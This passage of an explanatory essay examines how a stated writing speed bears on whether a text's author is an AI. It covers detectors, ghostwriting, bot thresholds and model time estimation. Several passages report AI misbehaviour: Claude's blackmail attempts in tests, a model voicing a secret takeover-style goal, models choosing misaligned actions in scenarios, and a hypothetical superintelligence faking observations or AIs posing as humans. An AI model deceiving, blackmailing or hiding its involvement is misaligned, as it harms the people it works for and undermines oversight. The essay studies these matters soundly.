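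For some documents, the prior probability of an AI author is negligible. No AI system could write a competent report in 1995, so if a report reliably dates from that year, a speed impossible for a human would suggest a mistake in the record. If the prior odds of an AI author were 1 to a billion, throughput evidence that multiplied them by 10,000 would raise them only to 1 to 100,000. But these low prior odds depend on the model treating the date as genuine, and a user may have made it up.

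### Why human-looking text can be weak evidence

An AI system trained on human writing can produce pages that look human-written. If people and AI systems would produce a given page about equally often, its content ratio is close to one, and the text doesn't help tell them apart. But imitating a person's style doesn't slow the system to a person's speed, so the throughput ratio for the same page can be enormous.

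Good writing is no longer clear evidence of a human author. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which readers trained in creative writing compared human and AI passages. They usually preferred the human writing when the AI had only instructions and a few examples. After the researchers trained the AI further on one author's books, the readers often preferred its text for both style and quality.

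But a preference doesn't show that readers mistook the AI for a person. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, published a more direct test of three programs that detect AI text. It collected 495 passages by 99 human authors, all from before 2022. Three AI models then wrote new passages, either from a short prompt or in the style of one of the authors after seeing five samples of that author's work. The detectors caught at least 99% of the passages from short prompts, but they missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the imitations. They missed 24% to 29% of the imitations of scientific writing.

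These rates give rough content ratios. One detector, Pangram, flagged none of the human passages, so the ratio for a page it doesn't flag is the share of AI passages it misses.

| AI text | Passages Pangram missed | Content ratio for an unflagged page |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0 of 297 | Under about 0.01 |
| Imitation, all types of writing | 30 of 297 | 0.10 |
| Imitation of scientific writing | 25 of 99 | 0.25 |
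| Imitation of scientific writing by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 33 | 0.48 |

A ratio below one favors a human author. The ratio in the last row favors one by only a factor of two, although this figure comes from just 33 passages. If the alternative is an AI with a short prompt, an unflagged page is strong evidence of a human author. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, likewise found that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, even when tools were used to disguise the AI text. Content is therefore a weak clue only when the AI imitates people well. A predictive model may also be better or worse than a detector at distinguishing AI text from human text.

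### A 6,000-word report in one hour

Suppose a log shows that a 6,000-word report was finished within one hour, the prior odds of an AI author are 1 to 99, and the content ratio is one. People take a median of 20 hours to write such a report, or 300 words an hour. Their times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The standard deviation of those natural logarithms, sigma, is 0.8, so about two-thirds of the reports take between 9 and 45 hours.

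One hour is far below the middle of this curve, measured in standard deviations:

(ln 1 − ln 20) / 0.8 = −3.74

The probability of a value at least that low is about 0.00009, or one in 11,000. If an AI would finish within the hour with probability 0.9, the odds are:

throughput ratio = 0.9 / 0.00009 = 10,000

odds of an AI author = 1/99 × 1 × 10,000 ≈ 100 to 1

The probability of an AI author rises from 1% to 99%. Even with a content ratio of 0.10, the figure for all imitations in Epoch AI's test, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favor of an AI author.

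These numbers are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to the spread. A sigma of 1 would raise the human probability to about 0.0014 and reduce the odds to about 7 to 1. The right value is hard to know because it depends on how often people finish in a twentieth of the usual time, and such cases are rare.

The calculation also assumes that the log is accurate. Somebody may have pasted in a finished draft, or a computer's clock may have been wrong. If a share e of human-written reports have a false short time, the human probability becomes:

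e + (1 − e) × 0.00009

| Human-written reports with a false short time | Throughput ratio | Odds of an AI author | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 0.1% | About 830 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 1% | About 90 | About even | 47% |
| 10% | About 9 | 1 to 11 | 8% |

At an error rate of 1%, logs falsely show a short time about 110 times as often as people really finish within an hour. These false times make up nearly all of the human probability, so the throughput ratio in this example can't exceed 0.9 divided by the error rate, however fast the work appears to be. The probability that a person would finish in ten minutes is about one in a billion, but if a log with a 1% error rate showed ten minutes, the ratio would still be only about 90. Help from colleagues or the reuse of old text would also raise the human probability.

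### One hundred reports in one day

The ratios from separate fast reports can be multiplied together only if the records are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. If they are independent, a hundred reports with a ratio of 90 each give a combined ratio in favor of an AI author that is almost 200 digits long.

Records from the same day often have a common source, and a single faulty import can give a hundred old reports the same false times. If this happens to 1% of human-written batches, the probability of seeing such a batch if humans wrote it is still about 1%, and the ratio stays near 90.

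A hundred such reports come to 600,000 words, eight times the daily output that would be implausible for one person. The extra volume rules out the already small chance that the person really worked that fast, but it doesn't change the chance of a faulty import.

A second record of how long one report took can be stronger evidence than 99 more reports from the same log. Suppose an email server also shows that the first report took under an hour, and that each source gives a falsely short time for 1% of human-written reports. If their errors are independent, both would be wrong for only one human-written report in 10,000. The throughput ratio would then be about 4,700, and the odds of an AI author about 48 to 1.

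### A field that is further along

Surprisingly good or fast work may change what a model infers about the world rather than about the author. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility in a footnote about exceptionally good alignment research appearing in the present. A model might infer that the field is further along in the world it is predicting, so that people could plausibly have done the research. This would limit how improbable the work seems, and so how strange the model's predictions become.

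The same could happen with speed. The report might come from a field with standard methods and ready-made data, where the median time is two hours instead of 20. With the same spread, about 19% of people would finish within an hour. If the model includes a 1% chance that the report comes from such a field, the overall probability that a human would finish within an hour rises from 0.00009 to about 0.002. The odds of an AI author then fall from 100 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, even if the log is perfectly accurate.

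This considerably weakens the argument when the evidence is a single report written in an hour, but weakens it less when the speed is more extreme. Progress in a field can shorten the research, but it doesn't make people type or talk faster, so it can't explain how a person wrote 6,000 new words in two minutes. Also, if people start producing reports ten times faster, a likely reason is that AI systems now do the writing, in which case the author is still an AI.

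### What a plausible speed shows

If a report was written faster than a person could write it, that is strong evidence against a lone human author. A speed a person could manage is much weaker evidence for one, because an AI can also take that long.

In the 6,000-word example, 10% of AI-written reports and almost all human-written ones take more than an hour. A time of more than an hour therefore has a throughput ratio of about 0.1 and lowers the odds of an AI author tenfold, from 1:99 to 1:990. An accurate log showing less than an hour raises the odds 10,000-fold.

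Even a tenfold change may be too much. An AI system may have to wait for a person's answer or for another program to finish, and a user may save the text days after the system wrote it. The document may also misstate the time by mistake, and somebody who wants to hide an AI's involvement can easily supply a false one. If half of AI-written reports had times of more than an hour, the ratio would be 0.5, and a plausible time would halve the odds that an AI wrote the report.

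A sufficiently capable AI could fake much more than a timestamp. Let b be Hubinger and colleagues' baseline probability that a misaligned superintelligence already exists and can fake anything the model observes, and let h be the probability of an observation if no such AI exists. If the AI would be certain to produce the observation, the probability that it exists, given the observation, is:

b / (b + (1 − b) × h)

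Because h can't be more than 1, no observation can push the estimate below b. A slow and entirely human-looking work history can leave it at b, while an improbable observation raises it. If b is 0.0001, an h of 0.01 raises the estimate to about 1%, and an h of 0.0001 raises it to 50%.

For routine work, it is a strong assumption that a superintelligence would certainly produce the observation, since it would have little reason to fake one particular sales report. Hubinger and colleagues note that if the AI is less likely to produce the observation, a user can safely condition on less probable ones.

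An ordinary AI system is also a simpler explanation for fast text. If no ordinary AI could have written the 6,000-word report, the one-hour log would raise the estimated probability of a superintelligent author from 0.01% to about 53%, assuming that the superintelligence would certainly produce it. With a 1% prior probability of an ordinary AI author, the estimate rises only to about 1%. For routine work, inhuman speed is mainly evidence of an ordinary AI author, and the danger depends on what that AI is like.

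### From an AI author to a misaligned one

A model whose training data mostly show AI systems writing summaries and product descriptions may predict a harmless AI author. But training data also contain fiction, news and research about misaligned AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how such text affects what a model predicts an AI assistant will do. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varying only the training text about AI.

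They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. Some scenarios came from articles and similar sources, others from textbooks. For two of the models, they had added invented documents in which AI systems faced situations like those in the article scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

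| Training text about AI | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added examples of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added examples of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

What the models read about AI clearly affected their choices. But a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% is not evidence that a model firmly expects AI systems to be misaligned. Adding examples of misaligned AI also made no difference in the textbook scenarios.

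Developers can weaken the fifth premise by adding examples of aligned AI to the training text, which reduced misaligned choices in both sets in the experiment. The effect lasted through further training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with those examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time in the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged training text.

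Marks and colleagues give an example of how familiar stories can shape the AI that a model predicts. They started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common goal in depictions of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that its training as an assistant encouraged this goal. Because the opening remark presupposed a secret goal, the example doesn't show how often a model would predict one without that hint.

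Anthropic similarly believes that Claude's blackmail attempts in tests came from internet text that portrays AI as evil (The Next Web, 2026). The company said its later training at the time had made the behavior neither better nor worse, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

None of this evidence gives the share of predicted AI authors that would be misaligned. If that share is m, then:

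probability of a misaligned author = probability of an AI author × m

If m is 1%, an accurate log of the one-hour report raises the probability of a misaligned author from 0.01% to about 1%. If the log has a 1% rate of falsely showing short times, the probability rises only to about 0.5%. Speed alone gives little reason to change m, because aligned and misaligned systems can write equally fast.

If the one-hour report carries a person's name, its speed suggests that somebody concealed an AI's involvement. Most likely, a person put their own name on an AI's work, but an AI could also be posing as a person. A user might add a human byline to keep the model predicting a human author. If no person could have met the stated time, that byline could make a deceptive AI author somewhat more probable.

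## Explanations for a high output other than an AI author

If one person could not have produced the work listed under their name in the stated time, the record is misleading about the name, the time or the work. An AI may have written it, but a team may also have shared the name, or the work may have taken years and been published all at once. Human explanations like these make such a record more probable even when people wrote every word, so they lower the throughput ratio.

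The probabilities of these explanations add up. As an example with invented figures, suppose a website has 200 reports, all under one name and one date. Of the collections of reports that people write, suppose 3% go online as a backlog on a single day, 1% carry one name for a team's work and 1% have wrong dates. About 5% would then look like this one. If half of AI-written collections would look like it too, the throughput ratio is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10, which raises prior odds of 1 to 99 for an AI author to only about 1 to 10. Comparing an AI only with a single fast typist would give a far higher ratio.

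Further metadata can separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What else the records would probably show | What would point to an AI author instead |
|---|---|---|
| A team under one name | Drafts by several people, and messages about who does what | Each document finished faster than any person could write it |
| A ghostwriter | A contract or payments, and drafts from someone else | The same, since a ghostwriter works at a human pace |
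| A backlog released at once | Creation dates spread over months or years, and no mention of recent events | Creation dates as close together as the publication dates |
| Copying or templates | Long passages that match each other or older texts | New wording throughout each document |
| Simple software | Fixed sentences filled in from a database, with the same errors recurring | Answers to questions that no database field covers |
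| False or missing dates | Default times, or sources that contradict each other | Independent records that agree on the short time |
| Fiction | A narrator, a publisher or other invented details | Real records outside the text that match it |
| A person using AI tools | Instructions and approvals at a human pace, with text at a machine's pace | No human decisions anywhere in the history |

None of these signs is conclusive. An AI can fill in a template, and several AI systems working together can leave messages that look like a human team's.

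### Teams and ghostwriters

Long before computers, people argued that some writers published more than one person could write. In 1843 the critic Louis de Loménie wrote that it was physically impossible for Alexandre Dumas, who would soon publish *The Three Musketeers*, to write or dictate everything he signed. Two years later Eugène de Mirecourt published a pamphlet accusing Dumas of running a novel factory, in which needy authors wrote the books and Dumas took the money and the credit. According to *Alexandre Dumas et Auguste Maquet* (Schopp, 2025), Dumas sued and a court sentenced Mirecourt to fifteen days in prison, but the novelist Honoré de Balzac thought the pamphlet was both stupid and sadly true.

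Dumas acknowledged having help. In a letter to a writers' society, he listed the novels that he and Auguste Maquet, a former history teacher, had written together in two years. The list adds up to 31 volumes, although Dumas gave the total as 42. He listed another 34 that he had written alone, which makes 65 volumes, or one every 11 days, not counting his plays. He attributed this output to both men working twelve to fourteen hours a day. He also admitted putting his name on some books that he had not read.

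Dumas and Maquet's partnership left the kind of evidence expected of a team. *Dans les archives d'un atelier littéraire* (Mombert, 2022) describes 101 surviving pages in Maquet's handwriting, which Dumas expanded into almost a third of *The Three Musketeers*. In a note from 1844, Dumas wrote that he had been without work for two hours and urged Maquet to hurry. In March 1845, three newspapers were each running a different Dumas novel. When somebody lost a roll of Maquet's draft that year, Dumas asked Maquet to stay up all night and write it again. In a note from 1847, Dumas asked him for 35 pages a day of each of two novels.

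Much of this evidence would be missing from the novels and even from the manuscripts. Dumas destroyed most of Maquet's drafts after using them and wrote out the final text in his own hand, so anyone who saw only the pages that reached the printer would have concluded that one man had written them all. In 1858 the courts rejected Maquet's claim to be a co-author.

A ghostwriter can also pass the work to another ghostwriter. According to an 1857 pamphlet that Schopp describes, Mirecourt needed a historical novel quickly and ordered it from another writer, who was too busy and gave the job to a third. The person who wrote the novel was two steps removed from the byline but still worked at a human speed.

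In *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*, Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018) searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found more than 9,000 people who had published more than 72 full papers in at least one calendar year from 2000 to 2016. At 5,000 words each, 73 papers would come to 365,000 words, which is more than an ordinary year's writing but less than a year at Trollope's average quota. Typing speed therefore doesn't rule out a single author, though the research behind 73 papers is much harder to fit into a year.

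About 86% of the names were from physics, where papers from large experiments list every member of teams that can exceed 1,000 people. In Stanford Medicine's *Scientific publishing how much is too much* (2018), Ioannidis said that the particle physicists on such lists are not really "authors". Another 909 records had Chinese or Korean names, and Scopus may have merged different people with the same name. Ioannidis and colleagues removed these groups and some other errors, which left 265 authors.

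They emailed all 265 to ask how they had published so much, and 81 replied. Common answers included working hard, leading one or more research teams, supervising many young researchers, collaborating widely and sleeping only a few hours a night. Ioannidis and colleagues then asked the 81 authors who had passed the threshold in 2016 how often they met four standard criteria for authorship of medical studies. Of the 27 who answered, 19 had failed at least one criterion on more than a quarter of their papers. Nine had helped to draft or critically revise fewer than three-quarters of their papers.

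These answers come from a small, self-selected group, but the publication records fit them. The 265 were sole authors of only 1.4% of their papers. Some cardiologists published 10 to 80 times as many papers in their best year as they had averaged at ages 35 to 42. Output often rose when a scientist took charge of a department and fell sharply when a successor took over, and AI authorship would not explain why output changed with the scientist's position. Ioannidis and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of misconduct, and that some fields define authorship more loosely than others.

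### Backlogs, copies and templates

Many documents can share a publication date because a publisher released them together. Ioannidis and colleagues mention three authors with many papers in single supplement issues of a toxicology journal, all reviews of fragrance materials. Telling such a backlog from mass production requires earlier dates, such as when the journal received each paper. If those dates are missing, the contents can help. For example, if 200 reports are released in May 2026 and each discusses events up to the month it was supposedly written but none after it, they look like a real archive.

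Standard formats also raise output. Three crystallographers each published more than 600 articles in one journal of crystal structure reports. Papers in that field tend to have few authors, so the reports' short, standard format is a better explanation than large teams.

Repeated text can make a word count very misleading. Suppose somebody publishes 100 reports of 2,000 words in a day, and 1,950 words are the same in all of them. The total is 200,000 words, well above the 75,000 that would be implausible for one person. But the new text is:

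1,950 + (100 × 50) = 6,950 words

A person could write that much in an exceptional day, and if the template already existed, only 5,000 words would be new. Comparing the reports with one another and with older texts is therefore sensible before calculating any rate. If each report is different throughout, copying does not explain the output.

Simple programs can fill in such templates by the million. Philip Parker, a professor at the business school INSEAD, developed software that compiles books from databases, and more than 100,000 titles have appeared under his name, including market forecasts and guides to rare diseases. Lsjbot, a program written by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, has created millions of short Wikipedia articles, mostly about species and places. Both were in use years before large language models could write a competent article. Lsjbot produces articles faster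 than any human could, but Wikipedia's page histories list its edits under a bot account, and its articles repeat the same few sentence patterns.

A high output can also come from a program that fills in a template. Such a program has no opinions about a lake or beetle it describes and cannot pursue an aim, so the source is a machine but not an AI author in the sense that matters for misalignment. A predictive model that recognizes templated text can easily continue it by filling in the next field. A template program cannot account for documents that contain arguments, or that respond to one another in ways nobody could have written into a template.

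### Wrong dates and invented ones

A speed calculated from a false time of writing proves little, however extreme it looks. Some false times are easy to recognize. Hundreds of files may have the same creation time to the second because somebody copied them to a new computer, or a document may be dated 1970 because many systems count time from the start of that year. A report may also cite an article that came out after the report's date. If there is no date, the best remedy is a record from elsewhere, such as an email that mentions the draft.

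Scopus sometimes merges researchers who share a name into one author record. If two researchers called Wei Zhang share a record, their combined output appears to be one person's, even though every paper and date may be correct. Affiliations with two distant universities, or papers in unrelated fields, would suggest a merged record.

A fiction writer can invent any rate of output. A novel might include a log of an office clerk who files a thousand reports in a morning. The log would be false without being a mistake, and the novelist may have spent a week writing that page. A publisher's name, a chapter heading or a narrator's comments would support this explanation, as would other impossible details that the characters accept without surprise.

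Unlike a backlog, fiction doesn't necessarily make the continuation safer. The author is a person, but the clerk in the story may turn out to be a machine, and fictional machines that work impossibly fast often have sinister motives. A predictive model continuing the story would then write what a human novelist thinks a misaligned AI would do.

### The 50-post threshold

The simplest way to use volume is to set a threshold and treat everything above it as automated. Howard and Kollanyi (2016) did this in *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, using about 1.5 million tweets from a week of the campaign over Britain's membership of the European Union. They defined "heavy automation" as at least 50 posts a day, or 350 over the week. By this measure, heavily automated accounts produced 14% of the tweets they classified.

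The researchers acknowledged two kinds of error from the start. Extremely active people might reach 50 posts a day, particularly by reposting other people's posts, and some bots post only occasionally. They said that most accounts in a wider group, the fewer than 2,000 that posted at least 100 times during the week, were not bots.

*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), a later memo on the presidential election, made the definition stricter by counting only posts with election hashtags. An account needed 450 of these in nine days to qualify. Of more than 3.7 million accounts, 4,160 reached that level, and they produced about 18% of the tweets.

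Fifty posts a day is well within what a person can write. Over 16 waking hours, that is one post every 19 minutes, and at 20 words each the posts total 1,000 words, an ordinary day's writing. By the memo's totals, the average flagged account posted about 90 times a day, or once every 11 minutes. But the 20 busiest accounts averaged more than 1,300 posts a day, or one every 66 seconds without sleep.

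Small error rates also matter because there were so many ordinary users. If one in every 2,000 accounts belonged to a person who really posted that often, these people would make up about 1,850 of the flagged accounts, or 44%. Kollanyi and colleagues accepted that the flagged accounts probably included some that weren't bots. They didn't give an error rate, and estimating one would require checking who ran the accounts.

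Critics pointed to real people who exceeded the threshold. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, a guide from an organization that helped journalists investigate misinformation, warns that the standard sometimes flags journalists who tweet a lot. It adds that other researchers prefer stricter cutoffs, which would flag fewer journalists but also miss more bots. In First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, Samantha Bradshaw, a researcher on the Oxford project, conceded that academics use different measures of what counts as an automated account.

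The threshold can be defended because high volume is hard for a propaganda campaign to avoid. First Draft's guide argues that a campaign can have a few accounts post a lot or many accounts post a little, and that the second option costs much more. High volume is therefore a reasonable first filter, but not proof. The argument also depends on the cost of running many accounts. A campaign that could run 1,000 accounts cheaply could have each post ten times a day and stay far below the threshold.

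The Oxford researchers described highly automated accounts as including ones that people occasionally curate or run with scheduling software. A single cutoff can't distinguish these from a fully automatic account, or from a retired person who reposts political news all day. Posting times might distinguish them, because people sleep, and so might the share of posts that contain original text.

### Composing and copying out

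A keystroke log seems to be better evidence than a count of finished documents. If it shows somebody typing an essay at 40 words a minute, a person could certainly have typed it, but they may have been copying an AI's answer from another screen.

Speed alone is a poor way to detect copying, because typing speed varies more between people than between copying and composing. Somebody who copies at 45 words a minute would pass for a fast composer. The pattern of work is more useful, since people who compose tend to stop before sentences, go back to insert words and delete what they have written, while people who copy mostly work straight through.

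Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, trained three computer models on several sets of keystroke logs to recognize these differences. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of copied texts a model detects with the share of the texts it flags that were in fact copied, and has a maximum of 100%.

| Task compared with free writing | Best F1 score |
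|---|---|
| Retyping parts of a speech by Steve Jobs | 99% |
| Retyping answers from ChatGPT | 91% |
| Paraphrasing answers from ChatGPT while typing | 87% |

Paraphrasing was harder to detect because it involves some composing. The two models that were best at detecting retyping scored only about 76% on it. All three models also did worse on logs from an experiment they hadn't been trained on. In these tests, CatBoost scored between 63% and 88%, depending on the combination of training and test logs. A program that calls every text copied scores 67% if half of them are, so at the low end of that range CatBoost was useless.

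The logs still contained information that the finished texts did not. Mehta and colleagues asked 44 people, including researchers and lecturers, to judge the texts without the logs, and their average scores were between 40% and 48%. The researchers' comparison with text-detection software is less convincing, because it used an older program than the ones that did well in Epoch AI's 2026 test. Forged keystroke timings fooled two of the three models until the researchers trained them on forgeries.

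Kumar himself does not think the method is ready to decide misconduct cases. In *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, Ferlazzo (2026) reports Kumar's view that it needs testing outside controlled experiments, and mentions the risk of false accusations and privacy questions about keystroke logging.

A human typing speed in a genuine log is good evidence that a person pressed the keys but weak evidence that they chose the words. Dumas's manuscripts had the same limitation as evidence of authorship.

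### When a person supervises the machine

Some work has a human name and a machine's throughput without anybody hiding anything. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the programmer who created the JavaScript tool Bun, reported porting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. About 50 AI workflows did the job and one engineer supervised them. Porting means rewriting a program for a different language or system, so the original code already settled most of what the new version had to do. Even so, the rate is extraordinary:

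535,496 / 11 = about 48,700 lines per day

If the workflows ran day and night, each one ported about 41 lines an hour, which a programmer could type. Matching their total output would take 150 programmers, working in three shifts at that pace for 11 days. The line count and the dates therefore fit a large team as well as an AI. Only the statement that one engineer was in charge distinguishes the AI from such a team.

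That engineer can't have read everything carefully, because reading all the lines in 11 days of 12 hours each would have meant 68 lines a minute without a break. The engineer must have relied on automated tests, or on checks of selected parts, for much of the review.

The authorship criteria in Ioannidis and colleagues' survey are more useful here than asking whether a human or an AI was the author of this code, because they separate jobs that one person used to do together: designing the work, drafting or revising it, approving the final version and taking responsibility for it. In Sumner's project, AI systems did most of the drafting, while a person could still set the goal, approve the result and take responsibility for it.

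For a predictive model, the drafting question matters most, because the model has to predict the next piece of text. Given a project history like Sumner's, it should predict code from an AI, with occasional instructions from a person. The supervisor makes a harmful continuation somewhat less likely, since an AI that is being checked has less opportunity to do damage, but at 68 lines a minute the supervisor could miss a lot. Supervision also leaves traces, such as rejected changes, or instructions that stop at night while the code keeps arriving.

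The opposite arrangement is also common, as when a person writes a report over three weeks and then spends a minute having an AI correct the grammar. A text detector might flag the result, but the author is human and the stated time would be ordinary for one.

### The same output in different years

The most probable source of a large output depends on the year, as with the chess game in Hubinger and colleagues' argument. When Dumas had three serials running at once in 1845, the only realistic explanation was a great deal of work by him and other people. By the 2010s, a program like Lsjbot was the likely source of a million similar encyclopedia articles, but a million varied and well-argued ones would still probably have come from many writers.

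In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts at once and attributed them to an AI model. A scientist publishing 72 papers a year, just short of Ioannidis and colleagues' threshold, would need about ten years to publish that many. If an organization had released 722 new manuscripts on one day in 2016, people would naturally have guessed that they came from an archive or were the combined work of a large institute, and few would have considered a machine.

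Both explanations can apply at once, as they do for these manuscripts, which an AI wrote and which were released as a batch. Because of the batch release, we can infer little from their shared date about how fast the model worked. OpenAI's attribution is much stronger evidence of who wrote them than their volume is.

Sumner's port of half a million lines in 11 days would have been just as puzzling in 2016, but readers then would have suspected an automatic translation program, or a company announcing the end of a project that had really taken years. In 2026, a reader of the same figures has good reason to think of AI first. A predictive model trained mostly on older text may not rate AI as the most likely explanation if it hasn't learned that such projects now happen.

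### Limits on submissions

Some institutions now limit large outputs instead of trying to work out who produced them. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept at most six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It said that AI tools made it possible to submit many applications quickly, which could unfairly strain its review process. One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency also said that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas.

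In September 2023, Amazon limited authors who publish through its Kindle store to three new titles a day. The company described the limit as protection against abuse and said it had not seen a spike in the number of books.

Amazon's limit of three titles a day allows 1,095 a year, more than any novelist could write, so it leaves room for backlogs, very short books and publishers with many writers. It stops only the most extreme mass production. The agency's limit of six grant applications a year, by contrast, is well within what people can do, and some researchers with large teams had probably exceeded it without AI. The agency was concerned about the burden on reviewers, which is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the forty applications.

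Rules like these also affect how to interpret later records. One investigator could have submitted forty applications in one round in 2024, though that would have been unusual. If a 2026 file showed the same number, a mistaken date or several people's applications recorded under one name would be a more likely explanation than in 2024, because the agency would have turned most of the applications away.

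## Whether language models draw this inference

A language model could get from a stated throughput to an AI author only with several abilities, and having one of them doesn't guarantee the others:

- knowing how long a piece of work usually takes people
- reading the times in a text and working out the interval between them
- knowing how fast AI systems work, including the model itself
- changing its prediction of the author because of these things

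Researchers have tested language models on human durations, timestamps and self-timing, mostly by asking direct questions. There seems to be no published experiment on whether stating how fast a text was produced changes the author a model predicts, although a relevant result could appear in work on another subject. The closest evidence is a single transcript from 2023, which doesn't involve speed.

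### How long work takes people

The best evidence comes from software, where teams often record the hours they spend. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compares time estimates by its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by developers with the recorded times for 1,000 tasks from JIRA, a program teams use to list tasks and log time. The model saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. In the table, 1 would mean perfect agreement with the recorded times and 0 would mean none.

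| Source of the estimates | Correlation of ranks | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after ten examples with recorded times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers did, but it was worse at judging how much longer one task would take than another. The developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21% (the squared correlations of logarithms).

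Claude also tended to overestimate how much time people need for short tasks and underestimate how much they need for long ones. A model with this tendency might flag a short memo written at normal human speed as suspicious, but accept a claim that someone wrote a long report in an afternoon.

Errors of this kind can matter a lot. In the earlier example of a 6,000-word report finished in one hour, people took a median of 20 hours, and an accurate log gave odds of 100 to 1 for an AI author. The table shows how those odds change if the model expects a different median and everything else stays the same.

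| Median time the model expects | Throughput ratio | Odds of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | About 450,000 | About 4,500 to 1 |
| 20 hours | 10,000 | 100 to 1 |
| 10 hours | About 450 | About 4.5 to 1 |
| 6 hours 40 minutes | About 100 | About even |

A model that underestimates the human time by a factor of three would therefore reach no clear conclusion about a report that should have left little doubt. The error matters less when the log is unreliable. If the log gives a falsely short time for 1% of human-written reports, the ratio is about 90 for the longest median in the table and about 48 for the shortest.

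Models look better in a later comparison, but it was an easier test. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave GPT-5 summaries of coding sessions and had it estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of those made by METR staff, and the correlation between the logarithms of the two sets was 0.83. But the comparison used only 34 human estimates and no recorded times.

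GPT-5's estimates were usually longer than the staff's, possibly because people specialize and so do their own work faster than a typical experienced engineer would. For one member of staff, the amount of code saved to the project each day explained about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's estimates, which suggests that the estimates depended on more than volume.

Neither check covers reports, letters or other prose. Researchers may also give a model more help than it would have in practice. For example, when *BRIDGE* asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long experts would take, the prompts included reference points across the expected range of difficulty. A document that a model is continuing normally contains no such reference points, although the ten examples in Anthropic's test made little difference to Claude.

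### Reading times in a text

In the experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues had six models judge which of two chatbot replies took longer to generate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without timestamps. When the timestamps and the lengths of the replies suggest different answers, the correct answer is the one based on the timestamps.

| Model | No timestamps | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradictory timestamps, plus token counts |
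|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 81 | 27 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 77 | 48 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91 | 93 | 74 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 97 | 83 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88 | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| QwQ-32B | 92 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Only the last two models were trained to reason at length before answering. The other four did reasonably well when the timestamps agreed with the length, but in those cases a model could answer correctly without reading the timestamps. Adding accurate token counts to the misleading timestamps pushed all four below 50%, apparently because the counts drew attention back to the length.

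The models also had to justify their answers, and Wang and colleagues used another model to sort the justifications. With contradictory timestamps, Llama-3.1-8B referred to time in 99% of its justifications, but only 48% of those answers were correct, so it evidently processed the timestamps but compared them badly. Qwen2.5-7B referred to time in only 14% of its justifications and mostly relied on the length or the subject matter. Justifications don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the difference suggests that a model can fail either by ignoring a time or by miscalculating the interval.

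The six models were open ones from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models might have given different results. A leading model in 2026 can probably subtract one timestamp from another easily if it reasons first. But a model that directly continues a document must use the interval while predicting the next word, without reasoning first or being asked about time. The scores of the models that didn't reason at length may therefore be a better guide to how it would perform.

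### A model's own speed

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from writing a one-line program to building a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. A ratio of estimated to actual time above 1 means the model overestimated how long it would take.

| Model | Median of estimated time / actual time | Correlation with actual time |
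|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two OpenAI models greatly overestimated their own times, while the two open models underestimated theirs at the median. The correlations for the open models are too small to distinguish from chance.

Models did much better when they only had to say which of two tasks would take longer. With randomly chosen pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other, they were almost always right. Garikaparthi then selected 26 pairs that were harder to judge, and accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%. In 11 of these, the task labeled as harder was expected to finish sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two.

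He takes this as evidence that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. That's plausible, but the result is weaker than it looks. A model that was guessing would score that low 3.3% of the time, and if all four models tested were guessing, there was about a one in eight chance that at least one would do so badly. Also, in one of the 11 pairs, the listed time for the harder task is slightly longer.

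#### Do models give themselves human durations?

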